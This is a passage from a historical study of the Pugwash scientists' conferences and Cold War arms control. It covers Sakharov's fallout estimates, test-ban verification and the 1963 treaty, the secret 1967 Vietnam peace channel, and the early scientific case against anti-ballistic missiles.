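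3. Carbon makes up about 18 percent of the body, and each decay deposits a known amount of energy. The resulting dose is 7.5 × 10⁻⁴ roentgens per megaton. (A roentgen is roughly a hundredth of a sievert.)
4. Sakharov assumed that 30 billion people would be alive at any one time, more than ten times the population of 1958. He took one roentgen to cause hereditary disease in one person in 10,000, and tripled this to include cancer and damage to immunity. Multiplying 30 billion by the dose and by 3 × 10⁻⁴ gives between 6,000 and 7,000 victims per megaton, and he settled on 6,600.

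Sakharov estimated that strontium and caesium raised the total number of victims to about 10,000 per megaton. He put all tests up to that time at 50 megatons, which implied half a million victims.

Sakharov's estimate, like the one scientists made at Pugwash in 1957, depends heavily on the assumption that harm is proportional to dose. If radiation is harmless below some dose, most of the estimated victims would not be harmed. The US National Academies still assumed proportionality in 2006, although doctors have never demonstrated hereditary damage among the children of Hiroshima survivors. Von Hippel (2022) checked Sakharov's other assumptions in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*. Sakharov's estimate of the future population now looks too high and his estimate of cancer risk too low, but the two errors roughly cancel. He also undercounted the tests,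 which by then totaled about 95 megatons. For the 440 megatons that countries eventually exploded in the atmosphere, von Hippel estimates 1.3 to 5.2 million serious cases from carbon-14, compared with 3 million when he scales up Sakharov's figure.

By Sakharov's numbers, the carbon-14 from 50 megatons would give someone living in the first decades afterwards less than a thirty-thousandth of the radiation they would receive from natural sources over a lifetime, too little for anyone to notice. Defenders of testing emphasized such comparisons. Sakharov answered that two world wars had added less than 10 percent to the century's death rate, and nobody thought this made war normal. He also rejected a comparison with car accidents, because cars make life better and a careless driver can be taken to court. Nobody could trace a particular cancer to a particular test, so the crime would go unpunished,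 and its future victims could not defend themselves.

Sakharov distinguished this harm from the danger of a nuclear war, which he thought might give everyone a lethal dose. His claim about tests was far smaller than the manifesto's claim about war, and he had much better evidence for it. But when he argued against a new series of large tests in 1961, Khrushchev told him in front of other officials that he would be "a jellyfish" to take such advice. That autumn the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history.

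### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

A government could detect another country's atmospheric tests from its own territory by sampling the air for debris. Underground tests were harder to detect because they produced only a tremor outside the test site, which could be mistaken for one of the Soviet Union's many earthquakes.

An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every seismograph should be a push away from the source. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, and the first movement is a push at some stations and a pull at others. Earthquakes also tend to send out stronger surface waves than explosions whose first waves are of similar size, and many start deeper than anyone can drill. These differences are clear for large events, but vibrations from wind, traffic and surf can hide the first movement of a small one, leaving seismologists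 unsure what they have recorded.

Experts from both blocs met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to decide whether a ban could be policed. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents, report that the experts agreed on a network of 170 control posts, which would detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then suspended their tests and began negotiating. But new American data suggested, wrongly, that the experts had been too optimistic, and opponents of a ban worked out elaborate ways a country could cheat. When the Western side raised the new data in late 1959, the disagreements grew. The Vienna Declaration had claimed that scientists of different nations easily find common ground, but they were soon disagreeing about a question of physics.

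American officials wanted inspectors to visit a sample of the doubtful sites and look for radioactive debris. Arthur Dean (1963) explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that when he was chief American negotiator, the United States wanted one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists said there were at most 60 such events a year in their country, which meant 12 inspections. American scientists thought there might be 100 or more, which meant a maximum of 20.

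Sampling was meant to make cheating risky. Suppose that 10 of the 60 unidentified events in a year are secret tests, that inspectors choose sites at random and that they always recognise a test. With 12 inspections, the country has about a 9 percent chance of escaping detection. With 7 the chance is 26 percent, and with 3 it is 57 percent. Real inspectors would do better, since they would go to the most suspicious sites first. A single secret test would probably escape detection even with 12 inspections, so the dispute was also about how much a country could gain from one or two small explosions. Robert McNamara thought the United States ran a greater risk without a treaty than with one.

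The Soviet government saw any inspector as a possible spy. It had some reason to, since Eisenhower had hoped that inspection would open Soviet society to "qualified observers". Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. Bohr's proposal for an open world had run into the same difficulty. In a December 1961 letter held by Oregon State University (1961), Pauling proposed a friendlier arrangement, in which Khrushchev would invite American and British seismologists to work with Soviet scientists. This happened only in 1986, on a small scale.

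### The black boxes

By the time the tenth Pugwash conference met in London in September 1962, both sides were testing again and the Soviet Union had withdrawn its earlier offer of three inspections a year. Participants discussed putting sealed, automatic seismographs, or "black boxes", on Soviet soil. The boxes would record tremors without foreign staff, and experts elsewhere could examine the records. Better data from near the source would leave fewer doubtful events and reduce the need for inspectors.

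The proposal reached the Soviet leadership within weeks. In *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, a private letter of 28 September, Khrushchev (1962) credited it to Edward Bullard, a geophysicist, and William Penney, who had led the British bomb project. Khrushchev offered to accept two or three stations on the territory of each nuclear power. He added that very prominent American scientists had approved of the idea, so "it appears that the scientists are already in agreement".

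Kennedy discussed the letter with his advisers the next day. Khrushchev had also proposed a five-year halt to underground tests while negotiations went on. In the recording transcribed in *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962* (University of Virginia Press, 1962), Kennedy objects that this would be an "unpoliced moratorium" with little advantage to the United States. In *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, sent in October, he called the Pugwash suggestions interesting but wanted many more than two or three stations. He also still wanted some inspections, because his scientists thought the instruments would leave the cause of some tremors in doubt.

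The Cuban missile crisis came later that month. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote that with the crisis over, a test ban should be easier to settle, and he offered two or three inspections a year. He believed he was matching an American offer of two to four, made by Arthur Dean to a Soviet deputy foreign minister. Dean insisted he had never gone below eight to ten. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied on 28 December that eight to ten was a large concession, since the United States had previously asked for 12 to 20.

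| Date | Inspections a year, Western figure | Inspections a year, Soviet figure | Automatic stations on Soviet soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3, withdrawn in November | not yet under discussion |
| September–October 1962 | "a modest number" | none | 2 or 3 offered; Kennedy wanted many more |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 | 3 offered; Kennedy wanted several in each of two earthquake regions |
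| April 1963 | 7 | 3 | nearly agreed |

Kennedy also complained that the three stations Khrushchev had named lay outside the areas with the most earthquakes, so they would detect more tremors but do little to identify them. Khrushchev agreed in January to move two of the stations. In the ten meetings that followed, the two sides exchanged station lists and measurements of background noise before the Soviet side ended the talks on 31 January, according to the *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian.

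In April 1963 Kennedy and Macmillan told Khrushchev that the remaining gap over the number of inspections reflected "two different lines of reasoning" (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, 1963). The West based its number on a fraction of the doubtful seismic events, so it could fall only as instruments improved. Khrushchev thought inspection unnecessary and had offered two or three visits purely as a political concession, so better seismology gave him no reason to offer more. Kennedy was privately willing to go down to six or even five, but Khrushchev did not move from three.

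The black boxes had narrowed one part of the dispute but may have worsened another, because Khrushchev seems to have read the American scientists' approval as a sign of what their government would accept. Kennedy had to explain that the American signers spoke only for themselves, that none had consulted responsible officials and that none was a seismologist. He had also heard that the proposal was Soviet, while Khrushchev was by now calling it a British proposal that the Americans had accepted. Officials in Washington valued Pugwash because they could disown what its participants said, as they did in this case.

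### A treaty without inspectors

The two governments avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. The United States had proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere, space and the oceans several times since 1959. Khrushchev had rejected it while American underground tests continued, and he changed his mind only in the early summer of 1963. Sakharov had urged Soviet officials to accept the limited ban, and von Hippel, relying on Sakharov's memoirs, writes that this time the leadership listened.

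Several other things were pushing Khrushchev the same way. He had just been through the Cuban crisis, and his quarrel with China was getting worse. In June Kennedy gave a speech at American University in Washington calling for an end to Cold War hostility. Khrushchev thought it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt. Pietrobon (2016), in *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy in the breakthrough*, draws attention to Cousins, an American magazine editor who carried messages between the two leaders and had visited Khrushchev that spring. Cousins campaigned against testing, but he was not a scientist and was not acting for Pugwash.

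The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests remained legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders. The treaty provided for no inspectors or black boxes, since each side could watch for forbidden tests with its own instruments. France and China refused to sign, and France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

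The three signatories had carried out about 540 tests by the end of 1962. From 1963 to 1992 they carried out about 1,250 more, nearly all underground, so the average rose from about 30 a year to about 40. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground testing routine.

The treaty was a great success for public health. In 1961 and 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union had exploded 264 megatons, more than half the total that all countries ever exploded in the atmosphere. If von Hippel's range is right, each further year of testing at that rate would have caused 400,000 to 1.6 million serious illnesses over the following millennia. The two governments might not have kept up that pace, but even a few more years at a fraction of it would have harmed a great many people.

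### The case Kennedy made to the Senate

Speaking on television on 26 July, Kennedy sounded much like Sakharov. He said the number of children who would get cancer from fallout might seem small compared with natural health hazards, but "this is not a natural health hazard—and it is not a statistical issue". He thought the loss of even one life, or the malformation of a baby born long after his own death, should concern everyone.

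Kennedy's formal message to the Senate on 8 August also mentioned fallout, but most of it concerned American security. He told senators that the treaty would slow the spread of nuclear weapons and that the United States could keep improving its own through underground tests, in which it had more experience than any other country. McNamara testified that the treaty would prolong the American lead, because the Soviet Union would now have to test underground, which was harder and more expensive for it.

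Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons had always been one of Kennedy's main reasons for wanting a test ban. In March he had said that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. He worried most about China, and in July he told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would consider joint action against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev showed no interest.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff could have defeated the treaty by testifying against it. In April they had argued that only energetic testing "in all environments" would keep the United States ahead. They supported the treaty in return for four safeguards: a vigorous programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing at short notice, and better means of detecting Soviet violations. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

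The treaty was absorption on a large scale. Pauling's petitioners had wanted to end all tests, both to protect people from fallout and to stop the arms race. Kennedy gave them protection from fallout but promised the military that the arms race would not stop. He seems to have cared about fallout for its own sake, since he had given "humanitarian" reasons for a partial ban in a private letter to Khrushchev the previous October. But he could act on that concern only because he could also show the Senate that the United States would lose nothing by it.

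### Claims of influence

British Pugwash maintains that the 1962 meeting and the discussions after it influenced the treaty. Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet group, made a similar claim in 1972, when he was also trying to justify his government's support for the conferences. Spencer, a long-standing member of the Canadian group and a sympathetic witness, writes in *Pugwash and the Bomb* (2007) that she knows of no independent proof that Pugwash influenced most of the treaties Millionshchikov listed.

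Khrushchev's letter of September 1962 is very good evidence for a narrower claim, that an idea from Pugwash reached a head of government. In it he took up a proposal that his government had not made before and said that it came from Pugwash. Few documents in the history of the conferences show such a link so clearly. However, he took up the proposal for a comprehensive ban, which failed, and the treaty his government signed ten months later did not require seismographs on Soviet soil. Pugwash may still have helped to keep the negotiations going. When the State Department sent the April letter to Moscow, it told its ambassador that one idea in it, a quota of inspections spread over several years, had also come up in recent talks between American and Soviet scientists. But neutral diplomats in Geneva had been suggesting the same thing.

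Scientists inside the American government probably had more effect than those at Pugwash, although some, such as Jerome Wiesner, belonged to both groups. Eisenhower's science advisers argued in 1958 that a ban was worth having and could be verified, while the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon told him the opposite. Bridger, in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, regards the treaty's ratification in 1963 as the high point of these physicists' efforts for arms control.

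Rubinson is much harsher, arguing in *Containing science* that the American government consistently defeated scientists who opposed nuclear weapons. It questioned the loyalty of those who gave moral reasons, including Pauling, and countered those who gave technical reasons by promoting scientists with equally technical reasons for disagreeing. Teller was the most prominent of these. He first argued for the clean bomb, then warned of secret underground tests, and in 1963 opposed even the limited treaty, so senators who wanted to vote against it could also cite a famous physicist. Bridger and Rubinson differ mainly over what to count as success, since the advisers helped to get a treaty but the arms race they had hoped to restrain went on.

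Von Hippel calls the treaty "an environmental, not an arms-control" measure. This describes its effects better than its origins, since Kennedy wanted it largely to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Von Hippel also argues that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged, and fallout had engaged the public as no other nuclear issue had. Once tests moved underground, most people stopped worrying about them, and governments did not open a comprehensive ban for signature until 1996. Khrushchev had predicted something like this in his September letter, when he was still refusing a partial ban. He wrote that people would believe the nuclear arms race was ending while both sides used underground explosions to build more destructive weapons.

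## The secret Vietnam contact of 1967

In 1962 an idea from a Pugwash conference reached Khrushchev within weeks. In 1967 a much smaller Pugwash meeting opened a private channel for messages, outside official diplomacy, between the United States and North Vietnam, which were at war and had no diplomatic relations. American officials code-named the contact PENNSYLVANIA.

The United States had been bombing North Vietnam since 1965 to make it stop supporting the communist forces in South Vietnam. Hershberg, in *International Peace Initiatives*, calls the deadlock over peace talks a "Catch-22". Hanoi would not talk until the United States stopped the bombing unconditionally. Washington would not stop until Hanoi promised useful talks or some restraint in sending soldiers south, and Hanoi regarded any such promise as a condition for ending the bombing.

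### From Paris to Hanoi

Rotblat met with three French, three American and two Soviet participants in Paris in June 1967. According to Pugwash History (2009), a blog about the movement, they came up with a formula for stopping the escalation of the war. One of the Americans was Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor who advised the Johnson administration on Vietnam. Herbert Marcovich, a French biologist active in Pugwash, agreed to go to Hanoi with Raymond Aubrac, a former leader of the French Resistance. Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese president, had stayed at Aubrac's house in 1946 and was godfather to his daughter.

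Others had asked Aubrac to use this friendship before, and he had declined. In a 2004 interview in Pugwash History's *Raymond Aubrac and Pugwash* (2012), he said the meeting with the Pugwash group had impressed him and that "any normal individual would have accepted".

Aubrac and Marcovich saw Ho in late July, but their important conversations were with the prime minister, Pham Van Dong. He told them that the American army was "not as terrifying as Genghis Khan", whose successors the Vietnamese had beaten three times. The Pentagon Papers' *Settlement of the Conflict*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, records that he would have preferred a public statement that the bombing was over but would settle for a stop in practice, a concession that would have spared Johnson a public climbdown. The visitors disagreed about what he meant. Aubrac thought talks might follow a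 few days after the bombing stopped, while Marcovich thought Hanoi might want a formal assurance first, even a secret one.

The Frenchmen had also proposed to Pham Van Dong that the United States stop bombing if North Vietnam did not change the rate at which it reinforced its troops in the South. Judging by American documents, this formula was probably closer to what the participants had worked out in Paris than to the administration's own proposal. In a note of 9 August in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume V, Vietnam 1967*, William Bundy, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, wrote that senior officials had just found the formula unacceptable. *A Lost Chance for Peace in Vietnam*, an essay by the historian Robert Brigham republished by Almendron, instead describes the Frenchmen as carrying the administration's proposal.

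Bundy called the contact a "rather tenuous channel" and wanted to use it only to suggest a secret meeting in a third country. He also believed that Aubrac was a Communist and proposed giving any message to Marcovich alone, even though Aubrac was the one Ho trusted. Pugwash had faced the same difficulty with its Soviet delegates.

### The offer of August

Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, had by now lost faith in the bombing and wanted negotiations. Pugwash History's *McNamara on Pugwash Role in Vietnam* (2009) reproduces a 1996 interview in which he recalled telling Johnson, "I know you think there's nothing in this, sir, but let me handle it." On 11 August Johnson approved a message that went much further than Bundy had wished. In it, the United States offered to stop all air and naval bombardment of North Vietnam if this would lead promptly to productive discussions, and said it would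 "assume" that North Vietnam would not take advantage of the halt during the talks.

As recently as June, Washington had insisted on a private assurance that North Vietnam would hold back militarily in return for a bombing halt. It now asked for a promise to talk and merely stated its assumption that Hanoi would not use the halt to step up the war in the South, which could go on at roughly its existing level. In the same message, Washington offered to reduce the bombing instead of stopping it, because a complete halt would be too visible for the talks to stay secret.

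Kissinger took the text to Paris on 17 August. Marcovich and Aubrac thought it significant enough to justify a second trip, but they objected to the word "if", which made the offer sound conditional. They suggested a French phrase that Kissinger translated as "with the understanding that". The Office of the Historian notes that the State Department accepted the change the next day. Marcovich and Aubrac also asked for a sign that the United States was serious. On 19 August Johnson agreed not to bomb within ten miles of Hanoi from 24 August to 4 September, which would protect the two men during their visit.

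### The raids on Hanoi

Between Johnson's decision and the start of this restriction, American aircraft bombed the Hanoi area harder than ever. They flew over 200 sorties on 20 August, more than on any earlier day of the war, and the heavy attacks lasted until the 23rd. On 21 August Hanoi refused the Frenchmen visas.

McNamara later wrote that the government had "failed miserably to coordinate our diplomatic and military actions". The official explanation was that bad weather had delayed raids planned earlier in the month. In a note to the North Vietnamese in September, Kissinger added that very few officials knew about the contact and that the government had not wanted to reveal it by changing earlier military decisions.

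Both explanations may be true of the air force, but Johnson knew about both the contact and the bombing. On 16 August, five days after approving the offer, he told his advisers that he wanted to destroy as many targets as possible by 1 September without bringing in China or the Soviet Union. At the same meeting, Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, asked McNamara to space out the attacks so that they would not look like a "Roman holiday". Brigham adds that Johnson approved further targets on 18 August, perhaps to hit them before a bombing pause. Johnson seems not to have considered how it would look to Hanoi to press the bombing while making a peace offer.

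Chester Cooper, a diplomat who had gone to Paris with Kissinger, wrote in *Memorandum for the Record* (Cooper, 1967) that without the visas, the State Department's plan was for the Frenchmen to give the message to Mai Van Bo, North Vietnam's representative in Paris. They did so on 25 August. Bo called the message "clearly significant" and agreed to cable it home, but he told them that Hanoi was too dangerous to visit because of the bombing.

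### Hanoi's answers and the end of the contact

Hanoi replied on 11 September. It rejected the proposal as a demand for conditions, and called it an ultimatum because it had followed an escalation of the attacks and came with the threat of more. Hanoi demanded that the United States stop bombing for good, withdraw its troops and recognise the National Liberation Front, the communist-led movement in the South. But Bo asked the Frenchmen to keep in touch.

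For the next five weeks Marcovich and Aubrac carried notes between Bo and Kissinger, who never met because Hanoi would not let Bo talk to an American representative while the bombing continued. This arrangement left much room for error. On 4 October Kissinger received a typed, unsigned sheet in the post from Rome, where Aubrac worked. It listed three ways of ending the bombing, two of them without any public announcement, and called an earlier North Vietnamese statement a "solemn engagement" to talk. The Office of the Historian's *Record of Telephone Conversation Between the Executive Secretary* and Kissinger shows that Marcovich had reconstructed one of the three options from his notes. When Marcovich checked the text with Bo that day, Bo disowned the phrase "solemn engagement". Kissinger called this a serious change of substance.

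Johnson meanwhile kept American aircraft away from central Hanoi well beyond 4 September, though he promised nothing. According to a note to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram from the Department of State to the Embassy in France*, Kissinger had reported that the Frenchmen thought a new raid on the city would end their usefulness, and that they would then tell the French president's office about the contact. Kissinger also thought it wise to show them no more than necessary, and they had promised to let him vet their report. Participants in ordinary Pugwash meetings spoke for themselves, but by this stage the two men were messengers whom an American official was trying to manage.

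Officials in Washington argued about whether the restriction was worthwhile. At a White House lunch on 26 September, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting*, Johnson complained that his government was "too quick to pick up what any professor may get going". He thought Hanoi was using the lull to rebuild and was duping the Americans. Nicholas Katzenbach, Rusk's deputy, replied that the tone of the exchanges had improved and that the restriction covered a very small area. He linked any chance of settling the war before the November 1968 election to starting talks. McNamara said Johnson had to show Americans that he would "walk that last mile".

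Three days later Johnson made the offer public in a speech at San Antonio, Texas. He said the United States would stop bombing "when this will lead promptly to productive discussions", and that it assumed North Vietnam would not take advantage of the halt. This "San Antonio formula" was the August message with slightly different wording. Katzenbach had wanted to wait for a reply from Bo, which he expected on 30 September, or at least to leave the formula out of the speech. Making the offer public helped Johnson with his critics at home, but it also meant that Hanoi no longer needed the Paris channel to hear his terms.

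On 8 October Kissinger sent a more specific version. If Hanoi confirmed that it would enter promptly into productive discussions, he would tell Bo the exact date on which the bombing would stop and suggest when and where to meet. Hanoi did not give that confirmation. In another of the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting* from that month, Rusk called the contact "a one way conversation". McNamara still recommended a pause in the bombing, mainly because he thought it would increase support at home for the war.

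The contact ended on 20 October. In *Telegram From the Embassy in France to the Department of State*, Kissinger reported that he met a "very distraught" Marcovich and Aubrac at the airport and was deliberately hard on them about the mood in Washington. Aubrac protested that Hanoi had softened its position by no longer demanding a public announcement and by dropping the demand for American withdrawal from its latest message. Bo refused to see them that evening. American aircraft soon attacked Phuc Yen, an airfield near Hanoi that Johnson had spared while the contact lasted.

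Brigham thinks the August raids ended the talks by strengthening the hard-liners in Hanoi, who could now say that the Americans were not serious. The raids certainly made Hanoi's first reply more negative. But Vietnamese participants in later discussions with McNamara said that planning for the Tet offensive, the communist attack of January 1968, had begun in March or April 1967, and that some officials expected to bargain from a better position afterwards. Hanoi might therefore have refused even without the raids. Hershberg warns that the North Vietnamese records are still badly incomplete, so the question remains open.

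### The channel without the argument

The August message dealt with bombing, talks and military advantage, not with human survival or even the number of people dying in Vietnam. Officials debating it talked about targets, public opinion and the coming election, while the North Vietnamese replied that the bombing violated their sovereignty. Marcovich and Aubrac acted out of concern for other people, but they carried a government's terms. The case therefore gives some idea of what the contacts Pugwash had built could achieve without an appeal to common humanity.

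The two Frenchmen's July visit produced Pham Van Dong's concession about a public announcement, and soon afterwards Washington dropped its demand for an advance assurance of military restraint. The Frenchmen also improved the wording of the offer, and for about eight weeks American aircraft stayed away from the centre of Hanoi. The Pentagon's analysts, who were scathing about some other go-betweens, found that both men had reported accurately even though they plainly wanted the bombing to stop. The analysts still concluded that the channel had accomplished little beyond clarifying the American position. Both governments took the channel seriously, but their terms were incompatible, and better messengers could not have changed that.

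Pugwash was only partly responsible for the access to Hanoi. It brought Kissinger and Marcovich together and persuaded Aubrac to help, but Aubrac was welcome in Hanoi because of an old friendship, not the fellowship of scientists. The offer probably did not depend on him, because Cooper had instructions to give the same message to Ole Algard, the Norwegian ambassador in Beijing, whether the Frenchmen delivered theirs in Hanoi or in Paris. Romania, Sweden and Italy also passed messages between the two sides at various times.

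### McNamara's claim about the Paris talks

Direct talks between the United States and North Vietnam opened in Paris in May 1968. In his 1996 interview, McNamara said that the San Antonio formula "ultimately was the foundation" for them, and that it had first gone to Hanoi through Kissinger. He misdated the San Antonio speech to March 1968. Nguyen Khac Huynh, a former North Vietnamese diplomat, supported him, saying that the contact had encouraged officials in Hanoi who were working on a negotiating strategy, and that the government had given its answer after Tet.

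McNamara is right about where the formula came from, but the talks did not begin on its terms. On 31 March 1968, after the Tet offensive had shaken American confidence in the war, Johnson stopped the bombing of most of North Vietnam without waiting for a promise from Hanoi. Hanoi then agreed to meet although bombing continued in the southern part of North Vietnam. Each government had given up part of its 1967 position. The offensive and American domestic politics explain this better than a message Hanoi had rejected.

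The formula more plausibly influenced Johnson's complete halt at the end of October 1968. That halt rested on an unwritten understanding that North Vietnam would respect the demilitarised zone between North and South and would not attack southern cities, which was close to what Washington had meant by taking no advantage. But much had happened in between. In March 1968, according to an Italian go-between, a North Vietnamese ambassador gave his "personal" view that no such attacks would happen once the two sides had met. This came closer to accepting the formula than anything Bo had said.

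Pham Van Dong told Aubrac after the war that the contact would have succeeded if it had come a year earlier. McNamara claimed that most of the people killed in the war would have lived if the two sides had moved to negotiations by late 1967. By his figures, 19,562 Americans had died in battle by the end of that year, out of an eventual 58,169, and Vietnamese deaths after 1967 ran into the millions. But the governments began negotiating just a few months later and did not reach an agreement until January 1973. Most of the remaining American deaths came during the talks. An earlier start might have saved many lives if it had prevented the Tet offensive, but Hanoi had prepared its people to fight and negotiate at the same time.

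## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972

In the dispute over missile defence, scientists made their own argument rather than carrying a government's terms, as two Frenchmen recruited through Pugwash did in the Vietnam contact. They argued that the United States and the Soviet Union would both be safer with few or no anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), rockets that intercept incoming warheads before they land. The Soviet prime minister at first called this argument misanthropy. In May 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that allowed each of them very few ABMs.

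### Why a shield might make war more likely

Before nuclear weapons, a defence could be worth having even if it let most attackers through. Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer and former head of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, explained why in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jack Ruina* (1986). A Second World War bomber did little damage on each raid, so shooting it down after about thirteen raids greatly limited what it could destroy. Because a single hydrogen bomb can destroy a city, a missile defence has to stop nearly every missile, and an attacker can always build more.

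Rani (2022), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, calls the case against ABMs the strategic stability argument. The argument is that ABMs fuel the arms race, since the simplest and cheapest response to a missile shield is to add enough warheads to overwhelm it. They also make a crisis more dangerous, because a shield works best against weakened retaliation from an enemy who has already lost most of his missiles, which gives an advantage to the side that strikes first.

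Suppose, for example, that country A has 350 warheads and country B has 300 interceptors, each with a 50 percent chance of stopping a warhead. If A launches everything, B can send one interceptor at each of 300 warheads and will stop about 150 of them. The other 50 warheads meet no interceptor, so about 200 arrive. If B instead strikes first and leaves A with 100 warheads, B can send three interceptors at each one. A warhead then has a one in eight chance (0.5³) of getting past all three, so about 13 arrive.

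| | B has no interceptors | B has 300 interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks with all 350 warheads | 350 arrive | 200 arrive |
| A retaliates with the 100 that survive B's first strike | 100 arrive | about 13 arrive |

By striking first, B avoids 250 warheads if it has no shield and about 187 if it has one, so the shield does not increase the number it avoids. The shield is dangerous because so few warheads would reach B after it struck first. A leader who expects 100 hydrogen bombs in return has a strong reason not to start a war, but one who expects 13, and who thinks war is coming anyway, might persuade himself that his country would survive. Thirteen hydrogen bombs on cities could still kill many millions of people. A's leaders can make the same calculation, so in a crisis they would have a reason to launch before B did.

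A would probably respond years earlier by building more warheads. Before B had a shield, A could land 100 warheads after a first strike. To land 100 against 300 interceptors, A would need about 233 warheads to survive the strike. If the same share of its force survived as before, it would need about 820 warheads in all. B would then face more than twice as many warheads as it did before it built the shield.

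The physicist Gell-Mann, in *Anti-ballistic missiles and strategy*, explains that interceptors are stabilising when they defend a missile base but not when they defend a large city. A protected base can still retaliate, so an enemy gains less by attacking it, whereas defending a city means it no longer serves as a hostage for its government's good behaviour.

### Millionshchikov changes his mind

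Murray Gell-Mann had worked on missile defence with other American scientists in the summers of 1962 and 1963. Their report to the government included estimates of how many nuclear weapons existed, which made it so secret that few officials read it. In January 1964 Gell-Mann, Ruina and Carl Kaysen, who had recently been deputy to the president's national security adviser, took the argument to the Pugwash conference at Udaipur in India. As a courtesy, they showed their paper to the Soviet delegation first.

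In *Meeting Millionshchikov*, Gell-Mann describes the breakfast that followed. Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the delegation and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, waited until everyone had finished their coffee. He recalled Niels Bohr's remark that a theory in modern physics had to be crazy to be correct, and said that the paper amply met this requirement. He said that people in Moscow stopped him in the street to ask how Soviet science would protect them from American missiles, and that a government that gave up such protection "would not receive a single vote at the next election". The Americans tried not to laugh, because Soviet voters had only one candidate.

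That summer Gell-Mann went to a physics conference at Dubna, near Moscow. He was working alone in the cafeteria when he noticed Millionshchikov, who had no part in the conference, going from table to table. According to Gell-Mann, in *Millionshchikov's message to me*, Millionshchikov sat down, asked whether Gell-Mann remembered the paper, told him, "Well, it's not so crazy," and left.

Gell-Mann recorded these stories in 1997, and they read like anecdotes told many times. The available accounts differ on where Millionshchikov changed his mind, but they all give the same year. British Pugwash reports that he later recorded changing it in private during a Pugwash meeting in 1964. Rani cites two American scientists who met him before and after the change and credited it to informal meetings in between.

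Jeremy Stone doubted that Soviet scientists had needed much persuading. In 1963 Stone, who later led the Federation of American Scientists, wrote a paper urging the Soviet Union not to build an ABM system. In an interview with Spencer (1995), *Jeremy Stone (FAS), 1995*, he recalled presenting it to a small group of Soviet and American experts in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a Soviet general called it an ultimatum and threatened to walk out. Stone thought the scientists in the Soviet delegation had understood the paper immediately and were waiting for permission to say so.

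If Stone was right, Millionshchikov was reciting the official line at Udaipur, and his message at Dubna meant that the line was softening. A Soviet scientist who had changed his mind would have said much the same thing as one who had just gained permission to speak, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart. The difference matters for judging Pugwash, because on Stone's account the mood in Moscow changed in 1964, and the conferences had less influence on it.

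Stone also remembered how Vasily Emelyanov, a metallurgist in the Soviet group, defended the American argument in articles at home. Emelyanov adapted it for communist readers, telling them that capitalists wanted missile defences because they would make a lot of money from them.

### A file in the Soviet foreign ministry

The Cambridge meeting was one of the first held by the Soviet–American study group, an offshoot of Pugwash that Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led on the American side. Stone thought its participants were better placed in their governments than those at ordinary Pugwash conferences. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*, Richard Garwin recalled that the group's Moscow meetings were held in the Presidium of the Academy, the body that ran Soviet science.

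American officials had begun making the same case through diplomatic channels shortly before the Udaipur conference. Nazarkin (2021), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, quotes the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told Dobrynin over lunch on 16 January 1964 that both countries could give up large ABM systems. Foster put the cost of such a system at $15 billion to $20 billion or more. The Soviet Union had already begun to build one around Moscow.

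*On Libya Antimissile defense* (Timerbaev, 2023) describes what happened to these messages. Roland Timerbaev was then a young Soviet diplomat, and his superior, Kirill Novikov, told him to collect every report of an American approach on missile defence. These included approaches to diplomats and to well-known scholars who took part in Pugwash. In late 1965 or early 1966 Timerbaev drafted a note asking the Communist Party's Central Committee to order a thorough study of the question. Andrei Gromyko, by now foreign minister, crossed out a three-month deadline and signed the note at once.

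The note caused an uproar. Alexander Shchukin, an academician and one of the chief advocates of Soviet missile defence, summoned Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times and asked him sarcastically how anyone could forbid defence. Even so, on 18 March 1966 Moscow told Dobrynin to find out whether the Americans would agree to limit ABMs and offensive missiles together. Foster was unenthusiastic about combining them.

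Timerbaev's account is the closest thing in this case to Khrushchev's 1962 letter crediting the black boxes to Pugwash scientists. It shows that conversations with Pugwash participants went into the file that started a Soviet policy review. But the link is weaker than in 1962, because Timerbaev was writing from memory some forty years later and the file combined scientists' conversations with official ones. Novikov had also concluded for himself that defending the whole country was practically impossible and would only provoke the Americans into building more missiles.

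### Kosygin's moral objection

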